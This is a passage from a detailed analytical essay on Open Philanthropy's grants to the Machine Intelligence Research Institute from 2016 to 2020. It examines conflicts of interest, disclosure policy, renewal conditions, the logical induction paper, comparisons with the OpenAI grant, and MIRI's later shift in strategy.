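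His defence followed from the idea of hits. He spent much of his time with the people who most shared his values and ways of reasoning, and he valued their opinions most. If he asked them all to stay out of Open Philanthropy's decisions, he might miss one of the rare great successes. He thought conflicts of interest would be a major problem for a funder looking for the charities with the strongest evidence, but that the drawbacks were less clear for a funder looking for hits, which would lose too much by avoiding such conflicts.

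As safeguards, he proposed that staff always tell the decision-makers about relevant connections, seek out opposing views before deciding, understand the main issues themselves where practical, ask how their relationships might distort their judgement, and get input from colleagues without such ties.

The MIRI grant did well on some of these safeguards. Open Philanthropy recorded the ties, sought outside reviews, had Dewey study the research agenda himself, and tried to keep Christiano from reviewing his own past work. The grant was weakest on the last safeguard, independent input. Beckstead led the investigation and Dewey did much of the rest, and both had disclosed ties. Of the three main decision-makers, only Karnofsky, whom the list of disclosed ties does not mention, could have supplied that input, and he had also written the case for tolerating ties.

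His argument also explains only why a funder should listen to its friends' ideas, not why friends should help to judge them. A program officer can hear a proposal from a former colleague and hand the evaluation to someone else. It is also unclear whether ties matter less when evidence is thin. A careful trial of a malaria treatment gives the same result whoever reads it, but a bet on unproven research depends on personal judgement, which friendship is most likely to affect.

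Open Philanthropy later adopted stricter rules. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, mentors, past employers and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team decides which conflicts are serious. Depending on the case, the investigator must tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps these rules. Under these rules, Beckstead and Dewey would probably have had to list their ties to MIRI, and someone other than the investigators would have decided whether the evaluation needed an independent reviewer.

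### The end of public disclosure

Readers can no longer see most of this because Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Staff still had to disclose relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. Open Philanthropy said that its thinking about what to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that had already been discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant.

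Vipul Naik, a donor who followed Open Philanthropy closely, lists a Facebook post about the change, dated 30 August 2017, in *Open Philanthropy Project*. The *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* notes that the database kept its copy of the old disclosures. The six names listed for MIRI are still there, though they no longer appear on the grant's page.

The concern for privacy is reasonable, because some disclosures were about friendships and living arrangements that a junior employee or a grantee's researcher may not want a stranger to find in a search. Open Philanthropy was also publishing less in general. It had stopped writing in detail about every grant because it believed it could explain its thinking with less material.

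But Open Philanthropy could have protected privacy without removing so much. It could have published the number of staff with ties to a grantee, or said whether anyone with a close tie had led the investigation. Other funders publish more. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Disclosure of Affiliations* discloses affiliations publicly and requires board members and staff to leave discussions of grantees with whom they or their families have a relationship. GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, kept publishing its *Relationship Disclosures*, which lists, for example, three staff members who had previously worked for IDinsight, an organisation to which GiveWell has recommended grants.

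The removal is weak evidence about the motives behind the 2016 grant, because it came a year later and applied to grants of every kind. It mainly makes the suspicion of favouritism harder to check. Open Philanthropy had published its account of the grant for donors who wanted a frank assessment of MIRI, and those donors would want to know that two of the three main decision-makers had disclosed ties to MIRI.

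### Hoffman's criticism

Ben Hoffman, who had worked for GiveWell, made a broader case against this closeness in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, published in April 2017. It opens with a three-year-old who could earn stickers on a chart for good behaviour and one morning covered the whole chart with them herself. Hoffman thought the effective altruism movement was now doing much the same.

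Hoffman began with GiveWell, which had won trust by predicting how much good a charity would do for each dollar. GiveWell then measured its own success by the attention and money it attracted, and as far as Hoffman could tell, nobody had gone back to check the predictions. In 2009 GiveWell made VillageReach, which improved vaccine delivery in Mozambique, its top-ranked charity, and VillageReach then received more than $2 million. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt its original conclusions about the charity but went on counting the money among its achievements. The reputation this record earned helped GiveWell start what became Open Philanthropy, which made grants whose results were even harder to check. Each stage relied on trust from the one before, and in Hoffman's view nobody had yet shown that the trust was deserved.

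Hoffman saw the same pattern in the Centre for Effective Altruism's new funds, which invited donations from the public. Staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy ran all four. Beckstead ran two, one of which could give money to the Centre, where he was a trustee. Hoffman wanted the movement to judge each project separately, check results before extending more trust, and give more responsibility to outsiders. He suggested Chris Blattman, a development economist known for running trials, as a fund manager.

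Hoffman did not criticise MIRI's grant. He might have liked more grants of that kind, since he asked why Open Philanthropy did not give large sums without conditions to AI safety grantees whose judgement it trusted. He also suggested Yudkowsky, among others, as someone who could represent safety concerns on an AI company's board.

His argument still applies to one part of the case for MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI credit for its early support of the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy had itself funded in the months before the MIRI grant. According to riceissa, those two grants, of $304,000 and $1,035,000, also came with disclosures, and the people named include Beckstead, Christiano, Steinhardt, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky. Several of the same people therefore judged the rationality workshops valuable, and that judgement counted in MIRI's favour. If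 they overrated the workshops, they would have overrated MIRI for the same reason. Any funder in a small field runs this risk, and the outside reviews of MIRI's papers could not correct for it, because the reviewers never looked at the workshops.

One reader answered Hoffman by comparing a donor to a diner, who may first choose a restaurant for its reputation but decides whether to return based on the food. Good Ventures, which supplied almost all the money, could talk to the staff, hear their reasons and check results after spending a small part of its fortune. Hoffman replied that diners can taste the food, whereas a donor who acts on a bad recommendation may never find out it was bad. MIRI's research illustrates the problem, since a theory meant for machines that do not yet exist may give no clear result for decades. Open Philanthropy's plan to reassess MIRI after two years was a partial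 answer, but the same staff would do the reassessment.

Other effective altruists made a more direct accusation some years later, when Open Philanthropy's AI grants were much larger. One critic noticed that many well-funded alignment groups were in the San Francisco Bay Area and concluded that strong connections with Open Philanthropy's staff were "almost necessary" for funding. The critic wanted to spread funding decisions among more grantmakers.

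Replies to this post show how hard it is to infer favouritism from closeness. One commenter pointed out that people who work on alignment tend both to meet Open Philanthropy's staff and to receive its money, so the two would be correlated even if knowing the staff had no effect on grants. To find an effect, a critic would have to compare people who do similar alignment work and differ only in whom they know. Another commenter listed Open Philanthropy's public grants of $1 million or more for technical AI safety in 2021 and 2022. On that list, more than half of about $51 million went to university researchers, including $14.4 million to professors at many different universities. This is evidence against the claim that connections are "necessary", but they may still help. The same commenter described a Berkeley community in which grantmakers and grantees share offices, parties and friends.

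### The OpenAI grant

The closest comparison is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, which it announced in March 2017, seven months after the MIRI grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI received $30 million over three years, sixty times MIRI's 2016 grant, and Karnofsky joined its board as part of the arrangement.

Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI were closer than any on record with MIRI, and it left its disclosure of them on its page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also counted its informal relationships there in favour of the OpenAI grant, because it expected them to make communication easier.

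The OpenAI grant appears to have received less scrutiny than MIRI's. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership. Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office and talked to OpenAI's leaders, other laboratories, safety organisations and their own technical advisers. Open Philanthropy mentions no outside reviews, no set of papers for advisers to grade and nothing like Dewey's 100 hours. It explained why the grant was so large, but added that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult".

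Wei Dai pointed out the difference in the discussion of Dewey's 2017 essay. All four advisers on the MIRI grant leaned towards machine learning, so they were likely to be critical of MIRI. For OpenAI, Dai could see no equally engaged advisers who were likely to be critical, such as researchers working on theories like MIRI's, and two of the usual advisers were OpenAI employees. Hoffman made a similar objection. The personal ties worried him because he could not find a clear and specific case for the grant. He said they would not have worried him if the grant had obviously been a good idea, and that nepotism was not his central complaint.

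One person who replied to Dai was critical of deep learning, OpenAI's main approach, but still thought the grant was a good idea. They agreed, though, that the published account of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy and that people were right to demand better.

The two grants also had different purposes. MIRI's main product was research, so it made sense to assess its quality. The case for the OpenAI grant was that Open Philanthropy could influence a laboratory that might build extremely powerful AI, possibly within 20 years. Reviews of OpenAI's papers would have been little help in judging that case. Open Philanthropy could still have commissioned outside opinions on whether a board seat would give it real influence, or on Hoffman's worry that the grant would make OpenAI look like a safer organisation than it was. It published no such opinions, though it may have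 gathered some privately.

The comparison therefore raises more suspicion about Open Philanthropy than about MIRI. OpenAI had closer ties to Open Philanthropy and received far more money after less documented scrutiny, while MIRI was examined the hardest. MIRI belonged to the same movement as its funder, but its method made it an outsider. Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research worked best when closely coupled with advanced machine learning, which counted against MIRI and in favour of OpenAI. If Open Philanthropy was biased towards people who thought like its staff and advisers, MIRI may have lost from that bias as well as gained from its ties.

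### Testing for favouritism

Open Philanthropy's own account largely establishes the claim of influence. People with disclosed ties led the investigation, years of conversation shaped the funder's interest in the field, and MIRI's shared values counted as a reason to give. This kind of influence need not be unfair. Because the grant was for general support, Open Philanthropy had good reason to care whether MIRI wanted the same things, and people who have known an organisation for years can judge that better than outsiders can.

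Agreement on goals is hard to separate from membership of a community. Open Philanthropy praised MIRI's values "particularly with respect to effective altruism". An academic who had never heard of effective altruism might have cared just as much about preventing an AI catastrophe, but would have had to prove it in some other way.

Most of the other reasons for the grant could also have applied to outsiders. Anyone could have written early about the alignment problem or brought new researchers into the field, although few had. GiveWell made participation grants to charities with no special connection to it. Some of the advisers and decision-makers who wanted to reward MIRI's early work had no disclosed tie to MIRI.

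The closest available comparison is Open Philanthropy's remark that it would give good academics about as much as MIRI, though it did not rate MIRI's research alone as highly as theirs. An outsider with the same reviews as MIRI but none of its other merits would therefore presumably have got less. That would be favouritism only if those other merits were not real, or if Open Philanthropy would have overlooked them in an unfamiliar group. The staff knew about MIRI's past contributions because they had followed it for years, and they might not have looked as hard for reasons to support a group they didn't know after the same reviews.

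The public record isn't enough to test this properly. A fair test would need outsiders who worked on AI risk, received equally lukewarm reviews and asked for general support. Few such groups existed in 2016, and Open Philanthropy published its grants but not a list of the applicants it refused. The nearest case is the new centre at UC Berkeley, which received a much larger grant in the same month as MIRI. According to riceissa, that grant had no relationship disclosure, which shows that an applicant did not need such ties to win a large grant. But the centre had a stronger academic standing than MIRI, so the comparison doesn't show how Open Philanthropy would have treated a weak-looking applicant it had no ties to.

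Open Philanthropy's treatment of MIRI counts against any strong version of the charge. A funder that wanted to reward friends could have skipped the reviews, since few people would have questioned a $500,000 grant to a well-known group in a small field. It would not have published findings that could put off the smaller donors MIRI depended on. Karnofsky's years as a critic of MIRI and Open Philanthropy's refusal to give the larger sum after the reviews also count against the charge.

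It is still possible that people who knew and liked MIRI gave it the benefit of the doubt, and half a million dollars, when they would have rejected an organisation they didn't know. The refusal of the larger sum does not count against this milder version of the charge, which claims only a small favour. The table compares five facts about the grant with the three readings of it.

| Fact | Sound high-risk bet | Reviews that could not measure the work | Insider favouritism |
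|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy commissioned eight outside reviews | Explains it well: a careful gambler studies the case against the bet | Explains why the results could be discounted, but not why Open Philanthropy paid for them | Explains it badly: the reviews could only make a favour harder to justify |
| It published harsh findings | Explains it well: openness about doubts was part of the policy | Neutral: MIRI had predicted the findings, but Open Philanthropy took them seriously | Explains it badly: publication could cost MIRI other donors |
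| It refused $1.5 million a year | Explains it if the chance of success seemed modest and better evidence was coming | Explains it badly: uninformative reviews would be no reason to refuse | Rules out a large favour but not a small one |
| It counted shared values as a merit | Explains it in part: a grantee's goals matter when it may spend the money freely | Does not explain it | Explains it well, especially the mention of effective altruism |
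| It paid MIRI partly for its time | Does not explain it: the payment had nothing to do with a possible breakthrough | Explains it in part: hard-to-judge work took more of MIRI's time | Explains it weakly: GiveWell paid other charities for the same thing |

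## The later grants and the test set for renewal

In 2016 Open Philanthropy also stated what it would need to see to keep funding MIRI. It later gave MIRI three much larger grants, so readers can compare those decisions with the conditions it had set.

### The renewal test

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after one year almost regardless of results. It thought its main questions about MIRI needed longer to answer, and that steady money would help MIRI plan. The harder decision would come about two years on, in the summer of 2018, when it was "likely to do a more in-depth reassessment". To renew the grant then, it would probably need to see at least one of these:

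- a stronger case for the relevance of the Agent Foundations research, and one that was easier to evaluate
- impressive results from the newer machine learning agenda
- new positive impact of some other kind

Open Philanthropy warned that its support would probably end after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. That condition is stricter than this list, under which MIRI could have qualified by running an excellent training programme alone.

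The test was also loose because Open Philanthropy said only that it would "likely" use it, set no thresholds and did not say who would judge the results. Almost any competent nonprofit can point to some new positive impact after two years. But the test committed Open Philanthropy to another review and gave other donors a standard to hold the funder to.

### Three larger grants

In October 2017, ten months before the reassessment was due, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3,750,000 over three years. It said this was sooner than it had expected and gave two main reasons. A leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants, and it worried less that a big grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

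The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018 to 2020, and it had to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, because depending on one funder makes an organisation fragile. MIRI had reason to worry about this too. Four days before the end of its 2016 fundraiser, Nate Soares counted about $384,000 in donations, compared with $597,000 in its 2014 fundraisers and $955,000 in those of 2015. He wondered whether smaller donors now expected Open Philanthropy to meet MIRI's funding needs.

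The 2017 grant also changed the decision to be made in the reassessment. Open Philanthropy had already committed money until 2020, so it had no renewal to approve or refuse in the summer of 2018.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant on top of the 2017 one. MIRI (2019) announced it as $2,112,500. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November, for a total of $2,652,500. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, MIRI planned to spend the money on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in its past write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount.

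Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750, in 2020. Its explanation was one short paragraph that repeated the 2019 reasoning almost word for word. MIRI said the grant covered two years. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders covered his share.

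| Grant | Amount | Length | Amount per year | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | MIRI's other merits, and doubt about the funder's own assessment of the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | One very positive review, and less worry about signalling |
| February 2019, with November addition | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Same pros and cons as before; a committee set the size |
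| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Same pros and cons as before; a committee set the size |

The four grants total $14,606,250 in general support. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work on AI safety.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy refused to give MIRI $1.5 million a year because it had strong reservations about the research. By 2020 it was giving MIRI nearly three times that, although it described the case for and against in much the same terms. Part of the explanation is that its "past writeups" included the one from 2017, which was more favourable than the original. MIRI had also grown, from a budget of about $2 million in 2016 to spending of $7.7 million in 2020.

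A funder can also give more without thinking better of the grantee. In the earlier worked example, each further $500,000 for MIRI was worth about 0.6, against 1 for a grant to a good academic, so the funder stopped after the first $500,000. Suppose the funder later has so much more money for AI safety that its next-best grant is worth only 0.5. Further grants to MIRI, still worth 0.6, are then the better choice, up to the most MIRI can use. This may be what happened, since Open Philanthropy's spending on AI grew a great deal after 2016, but Open Philanthropy did not say so.

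### Logical induction

The review behind the 2017 increase covered *Logical Induction*, a paper by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors that came out in September 2016, a few days after MIRI announced the first grant. *Logical Induction* shows how one method can both respect logical relations between claims and learn from frequencies, a question the two reviewed papers on logical uncertainty had left open.

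The paper describes a market in mathematical claims. Each claim has a contract that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 percent. Every day a program publishes prices, while a separate process slowly works through proofs and settles contracts. The traders are also programs, which use the prices to decide what to buy or sell. Each trader must be "efficiently computable", meaning its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a program whose prices no such trader can exploit.

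The digits of pi show why this works. On day n, the market prices the claim that the digit of pi at place 10^n is a 7. Soon no efficient trader can calculate the digit in time, and as far as anyone knows, the digits have no pattern a trader could use instead. Suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells 1,000 contracts takes in $150 and pays out about $100 once they settle. After 10,000 contracts the profit is about $500, and it keeps growing. The trader limits its risk by keeping only a few bets open and waiting for them to settle before making more. If the market charges 6 cents, another trader can buy and gain 4 cents per contract on average. The price must settle at 10 cents to keep both traders from profiting without limit.

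Traders also enforce logical relations. Exactly one of the ten possible digits is correct, so a set of ten contracts, one on each digit, pays $1. If each contract costs 9 cents, a trader can buy the set for 90 cents and make a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. The prices of the ten contracts must therefore approach a total of $1. *Inductive Coherence* ensured this total but not the 10 percent probability for each digit. The method in the paper on delayed answers could learn the 10 percent but could not ensure the total. The market does both because a trader can profit from either kind of mistake.

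Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a program can compute such prices, and that many other good properties follow from the requirement that nobody can exploit them. The price of each claim converges to a limit, and the limits are coherent. If a computer can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, the market learns to give them high prices, often long before anyone has proved them. It also learns to price claims about its own current prices accurately, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. An external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had asked why that paper's conditions were the right ones. *Logical Induction* has a better answer, because its condition extends an old argument in probability theory that anyone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

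The program is far from practical. It works through a growing list of all possible traders, combines them into one trader with a limit on how much each can lose, and searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. A trader that would correct an important mistake may come very late in the list.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Someone could replace the prices of the first million days with nonsense, and the program would still count as a logical inductor. A reviewer had objected to *Inductive Coherence* that a person who must act soon cannot tell how good an early answer is, and the same objection applies here. MIRI offered the result as a theory of good reasoning and did not expect anyone to run the program.

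"Logical Induction" got more attention than MIRI's earlier papers. Bloggers on mathematics and computer science discussed it, though Gregory Lewis, the critic who had bet against MIRI, thought the enthusiasm came from people already close to the institute. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with one of the bloggers, Scott Aaronson, but confirmed that another had been an unpaid intern there. Part of the work appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2017.

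### How much one review can show

Open Philanthropy wrote that at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning field generally considered the reviewer outstanding. It would not normally make such a grant based on one review, but it gave this one more weight because of MIRI's other merits.

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research and concluded only that it had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, which can be enough for a funder looking for rare successes to make a grant.

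A funder who asks enough experts will nearly always find an enthusiast, even for weak research. Suppose each expert has a 10 percent chance of being enthusiastic about a weak piece of research. If the funder asks ten experts, the chance that none is enthusiastic is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance of finding at least one enthusiast is about 65 percent.

The table compares this with strong research, which each expert has a 30 percent chance of being enthusiastic about. The numbers are again invented. The last column is for a donor who initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the research is strong, then learns only that at least one expert liked it.

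| Experts asked | Chance of at least one enthusiast if the research is weak | Same chance if the research is strong | Donor's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 56% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 47% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99% | 33% |

If the donor learns that exactly one of ten experts was enthusiastic, the estimate falls to 12 percent, because strong research would usually have won over about three of the ten. The same glowing review can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on how many people the donor asked and what the others thought.

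Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it asked about logical induction. Its count of twelve reviewers in 2016 does not answer this, since eleven of them judged only other papers. Few researchers could have met its description of the reviewer, which limits how many it could have asked. But interest in AI safety was one of the criteria, and a person with that interest is more likely than most to be sympathetic. The advisers were also still doubtful a year after the paper came out.

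Given these doubts, the review is fairly good evidence that MIRI could produce mathematics that a leading researcher admired. That matters because one of the two main findings of 2016 was a low opinion of MIRI's technical ability. The review is weaker evidence that the mathematics would make AI safer, which is what most of the advisers' scepticism had been about.

### The criticism of 2018

In early 2018 a philosopher of science who was interested in how funders choose research projects criticized the 2017 grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy had justified its 2016 grant of $500,000 at length, and she expected at least as much explanation for a grant more than seven times larger, but she found only a few sentences and an anonymous review. The 2017 grant was also more than double the size of the European Research Council's starting grants, which are worth about €1.5 million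 and are among the most prestigious in Europe.

She wrote to both organisations. MIRI did not answer. Open Philanthropy replied that its assessment rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning and that it did not have permission to share the reasoning or the reviewer's name.

Her main complaint was that nobody could see which criteria Open Philanthropy had used. She wanted it to ask a panel of experts, because a single reviewer may be biased or overlook something, and to check that the researchers were the best people for the job. She said it could also have published an open call for projects, split the money between two groups, or paid it in stages as a group met its targets. She did not want Open Philanthropy to avoid strange ideas, and gave the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents move. He was too confident, and the evidence was not good enough to accept his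 theory, but other scientists could have seen that it was worth pursuing. She thought experts could judge MIRI's promise in the same way, and that without such a check the grant looked like a "buddy system".

Several readers defended Open Philanthropy. One argued that its reasons were mostly in the 2016 account, and that the new page only had to list what had changed. The grant had grown two and a half times on a yearly basis, compared with seven times in total. The same reader thought long private conversations with a few promising groups would work better than a panel or an open call. A new field had no settled class of experts to put on a panel, the reader argued, and an open call would lead existing research teams to describe their current work as AI safety.

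Another reader pointed out that she had looked for journal articles, while computer scientists publish their best work at conferences, and that MIRI had papers at a leading one in 2016. This reader had once roughly compared MIRI with Norwegian computer scientists, who produced between half a paper and one paper per person each year, and MIRI seemed about on par.

These replies answer much of her case about MIRI's quality, but they answer her case about openness less well. Even a reader who preferred Open Philanthropy's methods to a panel agreed that it had not explained enough, given how little seemed to have changed in a year. Another asked why people in the movement acted as though they knew the funder's strategy was good when they lacked the information to judge it. She said this summed up her view.

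The need for anonymity also does not explain why Open Philanthropy kept private the review that did most to increase MIRI's funding. In 2016 it had published nine reviews without naming the reviewers. If this reviewer refused even that, Open Philanthropy could have asked someone else to review *Logical Induction* for publication, at a tiny cost compared with $3.75 million.

### The committee

Open Philanthropy set the size of the 2019 and 2020 grants in a new way, by averaging the votes of a committee. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, published by Open Philanthropy, describes a small group of its staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned. They read material each organisation submitted, discussed matters such as how much more money it could use, and then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees. Members could also vote to save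 some of the money.

An average gives more weight to one strong supporter than a majority vote does. Suppose five members divide a budget, and four would give an organisation $2 million while the fifth would give it $10 million. A majority would settle on $2 million, but the average is $3.6 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement and for its hits-based approach. The method suited MIRI, which tended to have a few enthusiasts and many doubters.

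Open Philanthropy set up the committee because it was struggling to supervise its grantees in the effective altruism community. It found it hard to decide how large each grant should be, and harder still to know enough about the organisations' strengths, weaknesses and impact, given how much of their funding it provided. It admitted that it was not giving them the "accountability, oversight and vetting" it ideally wanted to give. It also thought other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated.

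This candid admission weakens the case for the later grants. Karnofsky's argument for risky giving depended on knowing the field and the grantee deeply, and Open Philanthropy said it did not know grantees of this kind well enough. Open Philanthropy also published less about its grants to MIRI as they grew larger. The 2016 grant, by far the smallest, had the most thorough published investigation.

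The committee also bears on the charge of insider favouritism. Several judges are less likely than one program officer to be swayed by a single friendship. But Open Philanthropy described the members as "a small set of close-in people" and chose them partly because they knew the grantees. In *Hits-based Giving* Karnofsky recommended getting input from colleagues without ties to a grantee, but the description of the committee doesn't mention any such step. MIRI's competition also changed in 2019. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had compared MIRI with good academic researchers, but the committee divided its budget among organisations in the effective altruism community, so academic groups outside that community were not competing for the same money.

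### Checking the conditions

MIRI partly met the condition about its Agent Foundations research. The review of logical induction was more favourable than the lukewarm reviews of 2016, and Open Philanthropy said that the case for the research had become much more robust. But the condition required a stronger case for the research's relevance, and Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of its value. It also required a case that was easier to evaluate. Open Philanthropy may have found it easier because it trusted the reviewer, but other donors could not evaluate an unpublished review. In an essay from the same year, Daniel Dewey put the chance that this line of research would help much at 10 percent.

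Nothing suggests that MIRI met the condition about machine learning. The pages on the 2017, 2019 and 2020 grants don't mention any results from that agenda.

New positive impact of another kind is harder to check, because so many things would count. The 2019 page lists a fellows programme, workshops and internships, but as planned uses of the money rather than past achievements that justified the grant. Open Philanthropy may well have thought that MIRI's earlier workshops brought good people into the field, but it did not give this as a reason for renewal.

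Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the reassessment it had planned for 2018. The 2019 page came out about six months after the reassessment was due and refers readers back to the earlier write-ups. Staff may have done the work privately, or the committee's discussions may have taken its place. But the committee's reading of what MIRI had submitted was not "more in-depth" than the 2016 review, which involved outside reviewers and 100 hours of Dewey's time.

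The most generous reading is that MIRI passed the test early, in 2017. Open Philanthropy had promised to increase its support if a strong argument for the research emerged, one did, and it saw no reason to repeat the test. This is reasonable for the 2017 grant, which raised MIRI's support to a level that Open Philanthropy had considered arguable in 2016. It is less convincing for 2020, when Open Philanthropy was paying three and a half times as much each year as in 2017 but had published no new evidence about MIRI's research since then.

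### After 2020

The general support seems to have stopped with the 2020 grant. A 2025 version of the 2019 page lists MIRI's other grants from Open Philanthropy, and none is later than 2020. MIRI's own accounts of its funding do not mention a later grant either.

Neither side has published a reason. The simplest explanation is that MIRI did not need the money. MIRI (2024) reported that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had reduced its research ambitions. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, so its spending fell after that year, to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* gives the same explanation for the six years without a fundraiser.

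Other explanations are possible, but there is little evidence for them. Open Philanthropy abolished the committee in February 2022, around the time the two-year grant of 2020 ran out, and gave its work to two new teams, so MIRI would have had to persuade different people. By then MIRI was also reconsidering its whole strategy, and it later moved from research to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development. In December 2024 it said it did not know how many of those who funded its research in 2019 would want to fund the new work.

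In 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* said that the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants. The announcement came more than two years after the 2020 grant had run out, so it cannot explain why no grant followed in 2022.

MIRI returned to fundraising in December 2025. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI hoped to raise $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

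Moskovitz's donation was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's four grants and about two-thirds of their total. MIRI named him as the donor but gave no reason for the gift and did not mention Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called. His fortune had paid for most of the earlier grants, but it is unclear whether anyone at Coefficient Giving had recommended this donation.

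## What MIRI did afterwards and what hindsight can show

When Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, MIRI was doing very little of the research that Open Philanthropy had tried to evaluate in 2016. It had since started two other research programmes, lost most of its hope in technical work, and turned to campaigning against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

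### The machine learning agenda

In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's research might improve, particularly because of its new agenda on machine learning. MIRI put half its research team on this agenda (MIRI 2016). Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch were to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. They asked how people could safely give limited tasks to a very capable system built with methods like those used at the time.

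They began with eight problems. One was how a system can detect that its training examples are ambiguous. If its examples show tanks only on cloudy days and other scenes only on sunny days, they fit both recognising tanks and recognising clouds, so the system should ask a person when it is shown a tank in sunshine. Another was how to limit side effects, so that a machine told to build a house for a homeless family does not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials.

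These problems were much closer to the technical advisers' interests than logical uncertainty was. MIRI credited Christiano with many of the initial ideas and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussing them. In slides for a workshop that August, MIRI (2016) listed the assumptions behind this agenda, including that very general AI might arrive within 20 years and might closely resemble existing machine learning systems. The advisers thought the Agent Foundations agenda was especially unlikely to help in that situation.

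MIRI soon reduced its work on the new agenda because, according to its *2017 in Review* (2018), the problems seemed "less obviously tractable" than its others. *2017 Updates and Strategy* rated MIRI's progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It classed most of the machine learning work as error tolerance or value specification, which received a 1 and a 2. MIRI had predicted a 3 for each in 2016. Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017, as MIRI announced that summer.

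A donor who compared AI safety groups in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* had thought MIRI's turn to machine learning was a mistake, and was relieved that it had been smaller than announced. Most of MIRI's published work was still theory that hardly anyone else would produce. Open Philanthropy had doubted that MIRI would add much in machine learning, and this result supports that doubt. But three people worked on the agenda for little more than a year, which is a weak test of whether the problems were tractable.

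### Private research

In 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can, would probably come sooner than they had thought, partly because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI began a new line of research and kept it private, at first only until late 2017. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares announced that MIRI would from then on keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them.

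In its new programme, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce their errors. Gradient descent can produce very capable systems, but it is hard to see how they work. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand from the start, and it hired programmers to test its ideas in software. The purpose was still what Soares called "deconfusion", or learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of adding eight to infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can learn about from a textbook.

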